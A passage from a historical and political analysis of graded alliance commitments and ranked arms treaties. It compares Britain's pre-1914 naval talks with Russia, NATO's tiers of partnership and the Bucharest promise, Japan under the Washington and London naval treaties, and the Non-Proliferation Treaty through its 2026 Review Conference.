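German leaders complained about encirclement (*Einkreisung*) long before they had any secret evidence of it. Bethmann's predecessor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the Reichstag in November 1906 that a policy of drawing a ring of powers around Germany to isolate and paralyse it would endanger the peace of Europe. Britain had not yet signed its agreement with Russia.

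British ministers answered such complaints by denying that they had any obligations. According to Hansard, Asquith told the Commons in December 1911 that no secret engagement required Britain to give another power military or naval help. This was true but incomplete, because the British and French army staffs had been making joint plans for almost six years.

In 1914, a similar denial did damage. France and Russia wanted to draw Britain closer. A March 1914 letter from the Russian ambassador in Paris, printed in the German document collection *Verhandlungen über eine englisch-russische Marinekonvention* (1926), reports that the Tsar had raised Britain's role in the Entente with the new French ambassador. A proposal emerged for an Anglo-Russian naval agreement modelled on Britain's talks with France. In Otte's account, Grey tried in Paris to block the plan by raising technical difficulties,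 and in private he ruled out active naval cooperation with Russia. But he and the Cabinet let talks between the naval staffs go ahead to keep Russia friendly.

On 28 April, a few days after Grey returned from Paris, a member of parliament asked him whether he was aware of demands for a further military understanding among the Entente powers for action on the Continent. Hansard records his answer as "in the negative". This is defensible because the proposal was naval. In June, he went further and assured the Commons that no negotiations were in progress that would limit Britain's freedom to stay out of a war.

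By then the German government had the Russian side of the correspondence, because Benno von Siebert, a secretary at the Russian embassy in London, had been passing copies of the embassy's papers to Berlin for years. German officials therefore knew that the talks existed when Grey appeared to deny them, and had less reason to believe what he said afterwards. They had weaker evidence of how little he wanted from the talks. Siebert's papers recorded the hopes of Russian diplomats, so the German government formed an exaggerated idea of British intentions even though the stolen documents were accurate.

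The diary of Bethmann's assistant, Kurt Riezler, shows the effect on the chancellor. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch 2012, a reprint of a 1969 article) uses it to reconstruct his thinking. On 7 July 1914, nine days after the murder of the Austrian heir at Sarajevo, Bethmann described the rumoured naval agreement, with a Russian landing on Germany's Baltic coast, as "the last link in a chain". He was speaking privately to someone he trusted and had no reason to perform. However, the diary is an imperfect source. The historian Bernd Sösemann later argued that the July 1914 entries, which survive on loose sheets, were not written in their present form on the days they describe. Jarausch also cites a report by the Bavarian envoy in Berlin that supports the general picture. On 4 June, Bethmann told the envoy that Britain would join Germany's enemies in a war even if it did nothing provocative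 beforehand.

### Did Britain's vagueness matter in July 1914?

On 6 July, Bethmann assured Austria-Hungary of German support whatever it decided to do about Serbia. Jarausch calls this a calculated risk with three possible results. Austria might beat Serbia in a local war, which could split the Entente. A continental war against Russia and France might follow, which the generals thought they had a good chance of winning. Only the third result, a world war that Britain joined, seemed unacceptable to Bethmann.

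Historians who think the Entente provoked Germany can point to the "last link" remark and to Bethmann's later statements. In a 1915 letter, he wrote that the coalition against Germany and the country's growing isolation were among the things that had forced it into a policy of extreme risk. In 1918, he admitted that the war had been "in a certain sense" preventive. He had also told Riezler that the Entente knew Germany was paralysed.

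Others argue that Britain failed to deter Germany because its position was too vague. On 23 July, Bethmann told the Kaiser that Britain was unlikely to enter the war immediately. Grey did not explicitly warn the German ambassador until 29 July. That night, after the ambassador's report arrived, Bethmann sent urgent telegrams asking Vienna to accept mediation. If the warning prompted those telegrams, it might have had more effect three weeks earlier, before Austria had declared war on Serbia.

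Otte doubts that an explicit British threat would have deterred Germany. Grey feared that such a threat would encourage German leaders to seek safety in a preventive war, and he had some basis for that fear. In December 1912, Haldane told the German ambassador that Britain would not let Germany crush France. The Kaiser was furious and called in his military chiefs, and Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said that war was inevitable and the sooner it came the better. The meeting led to no decision for war, and historians disagree about its importance, but it shows that a clear British warning had reached the top of the German government and produced anger there as well as caution.

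A third group thinks that British policy was secondary. Fritz Fischer, the German historian who reopened the question in the 1960s, argued that Germany deliberately provoked the war to become a world power. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, writes that German battleship building and the pursuit of world power opened the way to the naval race. The first German navy laws date from 1898 and 1900, before Britain had come to terms with either France or Russia. Germany thus created, to some degree, the coalition it later complained about, and this order of events is a problem for any account that starts with the Entente.

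War came in 1914 even though relations between Britain and Germany were better than they had been for years. Germany had shifted money from its navy to its army in 1913, and the two governments concluded a long negotiation over the Near East on 15 June 1914. *Détente 1914* (Otte, 2013) reconstructs a plan to send Grey's private secretary to Germany that summer for a secret meeting. But the Germans saw their position against Russia worsening, because Russia's strength had been recovering since 1912. Bethmann told Riezler that Germany's position would be untenable once Russia had finished its strategic railways in Poland. The German generals said they could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

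The first two explanations can both be true if Bethmann expected British hostility to harden later but thought Britain would hesitate for the moment. Otherwise they seem to contradict each other, since the first assumes German leaders believed Britain was committed to their enemies and the second assumes they believed it was not. Benson and Smith modelled this situation, the interval before a pact is complete.

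Even so, the naval talks probably did less than Russia's railways to push Germany toward war. The generals would have argued for fighting soon even without the talks, which would have given them little reason to hurry if Russia had not been growing stronger. Britain's half-promise made an already frightened German government more pessimistic, but it was vague enough to let that government hope Britain would stay out of a war. Neither effect explains why German leaders were willing to risk war over Serbia.

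### NATO's graded ties

After the Cold War, NATO built a much more elaborate set of tiers than the Entente ever had, and it did so in public.

| Arrangement | What NATO offered | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership for Peace, 1994 | Joint exercises and planning, and consultation with a partner that felt directly threatened | Any promise of defence or membership |
| NATO-Russia Founding Act, 1997 | To Russia: a joint council, and stated limits on nuclear weapons and troops in new member states | A veto, and legal force |
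| Membership Action Plan, from 1999 | Yearly advice and reviews for candidates | A guarantee of admission |
| Bucharest declaration, 2008 | To Ukraine and Georgia: a statement that they would become members | A date, an action plan and protection in the meantime |
| Enhanced Opportunities Partnership, from 2014 | Closer access to exercises and information | Any promise of defence |
| Full membership | A promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all | |

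The Russian government did not at first object to NATO's lowest tier, the Partnership for Peace. In October 1993, the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, told President Boris Yeltsin that the partnership would be open to every state in the region, and mentioned NATO membership only as a longer-term prospect. Yeltsin was delighted, and Russia joined the partnership in June 1994. In December 1994, days after NATO's foreign ministers had begun a study of how to enlarge the alliance, Yeltsin warned at a summit in Budapest that Europe risked falling into a "cold peace". The partnership's terms had not changed, but he had welcomed it as a substitute for enlargement, and it now looked like a step toward membership.

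In the Founding Act of May 1997, NATO tried to reassure Russia. Its members declared that they had no intention, no plan and no reason to put nuclear weapons in new member states. They also said that "in the current and foreseeable security environment" they would rely on reinforcement in a crisis rather than permanently station substantial combat forces there. Yeltsin signed the act but continued to call enlargement a mistake.

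NATO kept to these limits for a long time. It placed no large combat units in its eastern member states until 2017, three years after Russia annexed Crimea, and even then it sent four battalions that rotated in and out. But the Act covered only where NATO would put its forces, not how it would use them. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined on 12 March 1999, and twelve days later NATO began bombing Yugoslavia without authority from the UN Security Council. Russia suspended its part in the joint council. Its officials were now alarmed by NATO's readiness to use force against a state that had attacked none of its members.

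### The Bucharest promise

In April 2008, NATO's leaders met in Bucharest divided over Ukraine and Georgia. The US president, George W. Bush, wanted to admit both to the Membership Action Plan, but Germany and France refused. The leaders compromised by postponing the plan while promising membership. According to a NATO summary (2011), the two countries "will become members", but questions about their applications to the action plan remained open, and foreign ministers would make a first assessment of their progress that December. Although the wording came from an argument among the allies, to a reader in Moscow it was a statement of what NATO was going to do.

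This time the pledge was public, and Vladimir Putin, then in his last weeks as president before becoming prime minister, said the next day that Russia would regard a powerful military bloc on its borders as a direct threat. Russian officials had been saying much the same in private. In February 2008, William Burns, the US ambassador in Moscow, had warned Washington that Ukrainian membership was the brightest of all red lines for the Russian elite, not only for Putin. He had talked to many people, including some of Putin's liberal critics. Still, a Russian official talking to the American ambassador knew who would read the report, so this is weaker evidence than a chancellor confiding in his assistant.

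Four months later, Russia fought a short war with Georgia. An investigation commissioned by the European Union found that Georgia had started the open hostilities by attacking the separatist town of Tskhinvali, after years of Russian provocation, and that Russia's response went far beyond defence. In 2011, Dmitry Medvedev, who had been Russia's president during the war, told officers that without it several countries would probably already have joined NATO. He was praising soldiers for a war he had ordered, so he may have come up with this reason afterwards. If it was his motive at the time, Russia fought to stop NATO's pledge of membership from becoming a guarantee of defence.

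Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022. Two months before the invasion, it published draft treaties that would have barred Ukraine from NATO for good. They would also have required NATO to pull its forces back to where they had stood on 27 May 1997, the day NATO and Russia signed the Founding Act.

### Did NATO provoke Russia?

The best-known argument that NATO's Bucharest declaration provoked Russia is *Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault*, a 2014 article by the political scientist John Mearsheimer. He traces the crisis to NATO enlargement, together with the European Union's expansion and Western support for democratic movements in Ukraine. He argues that great powers react strongly to threats near their borders, whatever the other side says it intends. In his view, Western leaders knew that NATO was defensive, but Russian leaders had to judge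 for themselves, and they had said clearly that Ukrainian membership was unacceptable. He considers the declaration a serious mistake and thinks the Georgian war should have removed any doubt about Russia's position.

Michael McFaul, US ambassador in Moscow from 2012 to 2014, replied that the timing was wrong. Relations improved after Bucharest and the war in Georgia. The United States and Russia signed a nuclear arms treaty in 2010, and Russia let NATO send supplies for its war in Afghanistan across Russian territory. McFaul had attended almost all of President Obama's meetings with Putin and Medvedev, and he could not remember NATO expansion ever coming up. In February 2014, Ukraine was neutral by its own law. Its government had changed, because protesters had driven out its president, Viktor Yanukovych, after he refused to sign an agreement with the European Union. McFaul and Robert Person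 later argued that Putin's greatest fear was a successful democracy in Ukraine, because Russians might want one too.

Kimberly Marten, a political scientist at Barnard College, thinks Russia's relations with the West would probably have soured even if NATO had not enlarged. In her account, enlargement hurt Russia's status more than it frightened its military planners, who for years did little to strengthen their defences next to the new members. This is useful evidence because moving troops costs far more than complaining, so it is a better sign of fear. But Russia was poor in the 1990s and may have left the border thinly defended because it lacked money.

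Putin's statements support more than one reading. He has often complained about NATO, but in July 2021 he also published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians are one people, and in June 2022 he compared himself to Peter the Great, who he said had taken back Russian land. If he believes this, a Ukraine outside NATO but firmly independent would not have satisfied him. The peace talks of spring 2022 suggest the same. Ukraine's negotiators were prepared to accept neutrality, but Russia still demanded deep cuts to the Ukrainian army and a say in whether other states could come to Ukraine's aid.

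McFaul's point about timing is the strongest objection to Mearsheimer, but it does not refute him. In 2010, Yanukovych gave up the goal of joining NATO and extended Russia's lease on its naval base in Crimea until 2042. NATO had not withdrawn its promise of membership, but the Ukrainian government was no longer seeking it. The quiet years are therefore consistent with Russia caring about the prospect of membership, but also with Russia wanting control over Ukraine and having a friendly president there. When Yanukovych fell, Russia lost both a friendly president and a government that was not pursuing membership, so the 2014 crisis does not show which motive Russia acted on.

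### Finland as a test

Finland, which had been neutral or non-aligned since the Second World War, applied to join NATO in May 2022 and became a member on 4 April 2023. Its border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long, so its accession roughly doubled the land frontier between Russia and NATO. Finland is also close to St Petersburg and to the railway that supplies the Northern Fleet's bases, where Russia keeps many of its nuclear-armed submarines.

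Russia did not use force over the accession of Finland and Sweden to NATO, which suggests that NATO territory near important Russian sites is not enough to provoke a military response. Putin said in May 2022 that their accession created no immediate threat, although he would respond to new military infrastructure. In June, he added that Russia had no territorial disputes with them of the kind it had with Ukraine. Russia did retaliate in smaller ways. It cut off electricity and gas to Finland, re-established a military district for the region, announced new units near the border, and in late 2023, according to the Finnish government, steered asylum seekers to the crossings until Finland closed them. In September 2022, Nordic defence officials estimated that Russia had sent most of the ground troops once based opposite southern Finland and the Baltic states to fight in Ukraine, which it is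 unlikely to have done if its general staff expected an attack from Finland.

This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the provocation argument, in which Russia reacts violently whenever NATO advances to its border. It is less of a problem for Mearsheimer's version, which gives Ukraine special importance because of its size, its position on the invasion routes from the west and the naval base in Crimea. He can also reply that Russia had no troops to spare. McFaul and Person would say that Finland had been a stable democracy for generations, so its joining NATO created no new threat to Putin at home.

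Finland also had stronger pledges than Ukraine. By 2020, both belonged to NATO's Enhanced Opportunities tier, which offered close cooperation but no promise of defence. Finland became a full member less than eleven months after applying. While it waited, it and Britain had declared in writing that each would help the other if attacked, and it already belonged to the European Union, whose treaty includes a mutual assistance clause. Ukraine waited nearly fourteen years between the Bucharest promise and the full invasion, and no ally undertook to fight for it. Russia may have held back from Finland because it was not afraid, or because it had no time to act and too much to lose. Its restraint towards the Baltic states, full members since 2004, is hard to interpret for the same reason, since Russia has harassed them but never invaded.

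### What made the difference

Secrecy made the German government's reading worse. Grey's denials might have reassured Bethmann if Siebert's papers had not exposed what those denials left out, and publishing the modest terms under discussion would have shown how far they were from a plan to land Russian troops in Pomerania. But disclosure can correct a rival's belief only when that belief is false. NATO published the Bucharest declaration the day it agreed on it, and Russian leaders objected to exactly what it said.

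In both cases, the rival paid more attention to what the ties might become than to what they required at the time. Yeltsin accepted the Partnership for Peace while he thought it would go no further. Bethmann saw the naval talks as the latest step in a series that began with a colonial bargain over Egypt and Morocco. Small pledges are therefore difficult to assess one at a time, since the partners may sincerely regard the latest as minor while the rival extrapolates from all of them. The Founding Act limited troops and nuclear weapons, but it didn't limit how many states could join NATO or how far east it could expand, which mattered most to the Russians.

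A rival's reaction to a pledge depended less on distance than on what the rival believed it stood to lose in the country concerned. Finland's border is as close to St Petersburg as Ukraine's is to any Russian city of that size, but Russia invaded Ukraine. There it believed it could lose its base in Crimea, its claim to a shared nation, and its influence over a large neighbour's government. A country's position also mattered. Germany lay between France and Russia, so a British promise to either one affected a war on two fronts.

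The most dangerous pledges were large enough to alarm the rival but too weak to deter it. Britain's ties with France and Russia convinced Bethmann that he would face Britain eventually, but left him hoping that it would stay out at first. The Bucharest declaration signaled to Russian leaders that they would one day lose Ukraine and Georgia to NATO, but gave neither country protection in the meantime. In Benson and Smith's model, a pact that takes effect this slowly should be among the safer ones, because the rival has little to fear from any single year and the partners have time to offer it concessions. Ukraine made concessions in 2010, and Russia used no force against it for the next four years. But that arrangement depended on one president staying in office, and when he fled, Ukraine still had the promise of NATO membership without any protection before it joined.

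## Do states comply with arms treaties that rank them?

Some arms treaties rank their own parties, so a government that joins in the lower tier accepts its inferior position in writing, usually in return for something. Germany before 1914 and Russia after the Cold War, by contrast, objected to agreements that other states had made. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a limit of three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the limits ended two years later. About 185 states have accepted the lower tier of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

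### What Japan got for its lower rank

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could barely afford. They agreed in Washington, along with France and Italy, to scrap dozens of ships, some of them half-built, and to start almost no new battleships or battlecruisers for ten years. Article IV of the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) set each country's total for later replacements, and another article did the same for aircraft carriers.

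| Party | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the US limit | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

The Japanese navy had wanted 70% of American tonnage because its planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific would need about 1.5 times the defender's strength to win. A 70% ratio would give the Americans 1.43 times Japan's tonnage, which was less than they would need, but a 60% ratio would give them 1.67 times. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, therefore considered 60% indefensible.

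The head of the delegation, navy minister Katō Tomosaburō (no relation), overruled him. He saw that the treaty would also make the Americans shrink their fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The navy was taking about a third of Japan's state budget, and in an open race Japan would probably have had much less than 60% of the American total.

Japan also got a limit on bases. The three Pacific powers promised not to strengthen their fortifications on many of the islands they held, including the Philippines and Guam for the United States, Hong Kong for Britain, and Formosa (now Taiwan) for Japan. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. The limit helped Japan a lot. American officers estimated that a fleet lost about a tenth of its fighting strength for every thousand miles it sailed from base. Hawaii is some 3,400 nautical miles from Tokyo, so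 by that rule ten American battleships sailing from Hawaii would have arrived with the strength of 6.6, against Japan's six. A large dockyard at Guam or Manila would have removed most of that handicap.

The Americans knew how far they could push because their codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. In late November 1921, Tokyo told its delegates they could accept 60% as a last resort if they got the limit on bases. Herbert Yardley, who had run the codebreaking office, revealed the codebreaking in a 1931 book that sold well in Japan. The book gave opponents of the treaty another reason to say that Japan had been cheated.

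### From battleships to cruisers

The five governments kept to the battleship totals, but they moved much of their building into cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have. The major navies soon treated the maximum as the standard size, and Japan built especially powerful cruisers. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit for cruiser numbers, mainly because Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones.

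Britain, the United States and Japan finally agreed on limits in London in 1930. France and Italy signed parts of the new treaty but refused the limits on smaller warships. Under Article 1 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, all five also gave up their right to start replacement battleships before 1937. The London terms gave Japan a better overall ratio than it had in battleships:

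| Class | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

The United States also agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers. Until they were finished, Japan would have 72% of the American tonnage in that class as well.

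No inspectors checked compliance. Governments reported the size of their own ships, and some reports were false. Several Japanese and Italian heavy cruisers were well over the 10,000-ton limit, and foreign navies could suspect this but not prove it. The cheating gave Japan somewhat better ships than its quota allowed, but it did not change the ranking.

### Why Japan left

On 29 December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. At a last conference in London a year later, its delegates demanded a "common upper limit", the same ceiling for all three navies. Britain and the United States refused, and the Japanese walked out in January 1936. Notice from one party ended the Washington treaty for all of them, so its limits lapsed on 31 December 1936.

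The ratio alone is a poor explanation for Japan's withdrawal. Japan had accepted a 60% ratio in battleships since 1922, and in 1930 its overall ratio in smaller warships rose to almost exactly the 70% its planners had asked for. It also built close to its limits while the United States stayed well below its own, so the actual gap between the fleets was smaller than the treaties allowed. France and Italy had much lower quotas than Japan, and neither gave notice of withdrawal.

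Japan's domestic politics fit the timing better. The navy had split into a Treaty Faction, which accepted the limits, and a Fleet Faction led by Katō Kanji, which wanted parity with the United States. In 1930, Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overrode the naval staff to get the London treaty ratified, and his opponents accused him of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the next year. In May 1932, young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, and party government ended. Over the following two years, the navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, forced leading members of the Treaty Faction into retirement, leaving few senior officers to argue against withdrawal by the time Japan gave notice.

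Japan's expansion in China also played a part. The Japanese army seized Manchuria in September 1931, which made a clash with the United States more likely and a small navy riskier. In an open letter of February 1932, the US secretary of state, Henry Stimson, wrote that the United States had accepted limits on its fleet and bases partly because the powers had promised at the same conference to respect China's territory. He implied that the Americans might reconsider those limits if Japan broke that promise. But the revolt against the London treaty began more than a year before the army moved in Manchuria, so the expansion cannot have started it.

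The domestic struggle probably explains when Japan left, and Manchuria helps explain why the winners wanted a navy without limits. The ratio gave them a grievance that the public understood. A slightly more generous ranking would probably not have kept Japan in, since it demanded equality in 1935 rather than the 70% its navy had once called sufficient.

The Fleet Faction expected Japan to do better without the treaty. It planned a few enormous battleships with 18-inch guns, which the Americans could match only by building ships too wide for the Panama Canal. But in 1940, the US Congress voted to expand the American fleet by about 70%. The following year, Japanese planners calculated that their fleet would fall from about 70% of American strength to 30% by 1944. Some of them took this as a reason to fight soon, the motive that Benson and Smith modelled for alliances.

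### The nuclear ranking

The NPT's upper tier contains the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967. That date fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no state could qualify with a hurried test. China, which first tested a bomb in October 1964, was the last to qualify. China and France did not join the treaty until 1992.

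| Subject | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (Articles I and II) | May not hand them over or help other states to make them | May not make or acquire them |
| Inspections (Article III) | None required, though all five allow some voluntarily | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks all civilian nuclear material |
| Nuclear energy (Article IV) | A right to peaceful use | The same right, and access to technology |
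| Disarmament (Article VI) | Negotiate in good faith | The same |
| Withdrawal (Article X) | Three months' notice | The same |

Article VI is the main concession the lower tier got for accepting its rank. It commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament, though it matters mostly for the five that have weapons to give up. It sets no deadline. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the parties must conclude these negotiations as well as hold them. By then the lower tier had lost its best source of leverage, because in 1995 the parties had indefinitely extended a treaty that originally ran for only 25 years. The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026) lists later promises, including 13 steps towards disarmament in 2000 and a 64-point plan in 2010.

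The number of nuclear weapons fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) takes the later figure from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and adds that the United States and Russia hold 90% of the total. Most of the fall came from deals between those two countries, and the last treaty that limited their arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. All five states are now modernising or expanding their forces. A lower-tier government can reasonably say that the five have kept only part of their side of the bargain.

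Under Article X, any party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it needs no one's permission. Unlike Japan's notice in 1934, a notice of withdrawal under Article X leaves the treaty in force for everyone else.

### India's objection and North Korea's exit

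India took part in the talks that led to the NPT and then refused to sign. Its diplomats had asked for a treaty in which the nuclear powers would stop adding to their arsenals while other states gave up the option of building one. The final treaty banned other states from acquiring nuclear weapons but only committed the nuclear powers to negotiate over theirs. In 1998, after India had tested nuclear weapons, Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in an essay in *Foreign Affairs*.

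The Non-Proliferation Treaty's terms were unfair, but they explain little of what India did. Almost every other state without nuclear weapons faced the same terms and eventually signed. India also had reason to want its own bomb whatever the treaty's terms, because it had lost a border war with China in 1962 and watched China test a bomb two years later.

India tested its first nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls, and India spent three decades largely cut off from the nuclear trade. In September 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group exempted India from its ban on sales to states without full inspections. In return, India put its civilian reactors under inspection and repeated its promise not to test, but it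 kept its weapons and military reactors.

Supporters said the deal with India brought a responsible state partly inside the non-proliferation system. Critics said it gave a country outside the NPT the benefits that others had given up nuclear weapons to get. The United States also wanted India as a partner against a rising China, so political alignment had become a way around the NPT's cutoff date for nuclear-weapon states. China accepted the exemption but then sold Pakistan two more reactors, claiming that an older contract covered them. It has since opposed India's full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

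North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, under Soviet pressure and with the promise of Soviet reactors. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found inconsistencies in its account of its plutonium. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was withdrawing, but it suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect and later agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002 after US officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003, North Korea declared that it would leave the treaty the next day, because it had already served 89 days of its notice in 1993. It tested a bomb in 2006. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, and the UN's count of 191 parties still includes North Korea.

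North Korea did much of its preparation for nuclear weapons while it was a party to the NPT, so counting only withdrawals makes the treaty look more successful than it was. Iraq and Libya also ran secret weapons programmes as members. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, claims only that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

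### Does the NPT reduce weapons programmes?

Comparing parties with non-parties involves the same selection effect as the alliance data, but here it makes the treaty look more effective than it is, because states that never wanted nuclear weapons are the most likely to join. In a hypothetical case, 150 states have no interest in nuclear weapons, and all of them sign. Another 20 are interested, each with a 20% chance of starting a programme, and half of them sign. If the treaty had no effect, the 160 parties would still start about two programmes, a rate of 1.25%, and the ten non-parties would also start about two, a rate of 20%, so the treaty would appear to cut the risk by 94%.

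Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this bias in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each state's general willingness to accept nuclear commitments from its record of joining other agreements, then compared NPT parties with non-parties that had similar estimates. Parties were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu think that inspections and shared information make cheating riskier, and that domestic politics also helps keep governments to their commitments.

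Fuhrmann and Lupu's method depends on how well a state's other treaties reveal whether it wants nuclear weapons. A government could sign several nuclear agreements that don't constrain it and avoid only the one that would stop its weapons programme. Almost every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which also leaves few non-members for comparison. Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined, and the first three have nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu listed 13 quantitative studies of the question, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that the results vary and asks whether this kind of data can settle it.

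A treaty can also change the behaviour of states that never join, for example by making exporters more careful about what they sell. Comparing parties with non-parties would miss that effect, because it lowers the risk in both groups.

### Who enforces the ranking

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, examined how the superpowers responded to states that stayed out of the NPT or cheated on it. Scholars had usually described the treaty either as a grand bargain that most states freely accept or as a cartel that the superpowers impose. Coe and Vaynman argue that the bargain and the cartel depend on each other. Some states will give up the bomb only if the superpowers jointly coerce them, but this is feasible only if most states comply without coercion.

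Suppose 100 states could build a nuclear bomb, and having one would be worth 1 to the first, 2 to the second and so on up to 100. A bargain that gives each complying state reactors and some confidence in its neighbours is worth 90. Only ten states would then prefer the bomb, and two superpowers acting together might stop ten. Without the bargain, they would have to stop all 100. Now suppose one superpower protects a few of the ten, and they get their bombs. Their neighbours feel less safe, so the bargain's value drops to 70 and 30 states prefer the bomb.

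Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the superpowers' early experience of proliferation, which had disrupted their alliances. They document cooperation in writing and enforcing the NPT, and find support for their theory in a dataset of superpower reactions to states that did not join or comply. In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty. In 1977, Soviet officials told the Americans about what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert, and both governments pressed South Africa not to use it. The United States also made South Korea and Taiwan, its own partners, stop their nuclear weapons work.

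Neither superpower enforced the rule consistently. The United States tolerated Israel's bomb from 1969. During the 1980s, it kept sending aid to Pakistan despite strong evidence of a weapons programme, because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Both cases fit the theory, since enforcement failed where a superpower valued the state more than the rule. But this makes the theory harder to test, because researchers have to measure how much a superpower valued a state without relying on whether it enforced the rule.

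Coe and Vaynman conclude that the nuclear nonproliferation regime has substantially reduced proliferation. Bribes also contributed to this reduction. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* describes superpowers offering each state a suitable mix of threats and rewards across many separate local rivalries. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* gives more weight to suppliers, who can hold back nuclear technology as long as they act as a cartel. It predicts more proliferation if great-power competition makes suppliers compete for customers.

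### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT parties meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to adopt a final document by consensus. Their eleventh conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without one, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main obstacle was a paragraph saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told them that the United States insisted on it. Iran rejected the paragraph and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text to the delegates.

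Despite the quarrel over Iran, the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments on their own disarmament from the draft, according to Flatoff and Kimball, even while accusing each other of secret tests and arms build-ups. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deletions included the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. The lower tier saved some language supporting the nuclear test ban, which the United States had tried to remove. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said afterwards that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume that other states would keep their promises if the nuclear powers did not honour Article VI.

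Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each broke down over a single regional issue. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a plan for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia did so in 2022 over a nuclear power plant it had occupied in Ukraine. Upper-tier states caused these two failures and shared the blame for the latest one, so on this evidence the lower tier has not rejected its rank.

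The treaty remains legally in force, and the next conference is due in 2031. In November 2026, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found the parties still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

Enforcement has weakened more clearly than membership. When the IAEA's governing board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, Russia and China voted in favour, and the Council later imposed several rounds of sanctions. The board reported Iran again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with Russia and China voting against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because both countries have a veto.

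Iranian politicians are openly debating whether to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026), written for a US think tank hostile to Iran's government, reports that the hardline Paydari Front called for withdrawal on 24 October. The Front objected to the division between nuclear haves and have-nots, but it also argued that the recent wars had shown that Iran needed a deterrent. A week later, the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran was still a party to the treaty and kept its commitments. *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that the head of the parliament's security committee told reporters on 23 November that deputies could pass an exit law very quickly if the leadership decided on one. It adds that the Kremlin does not want Iran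 to leave.

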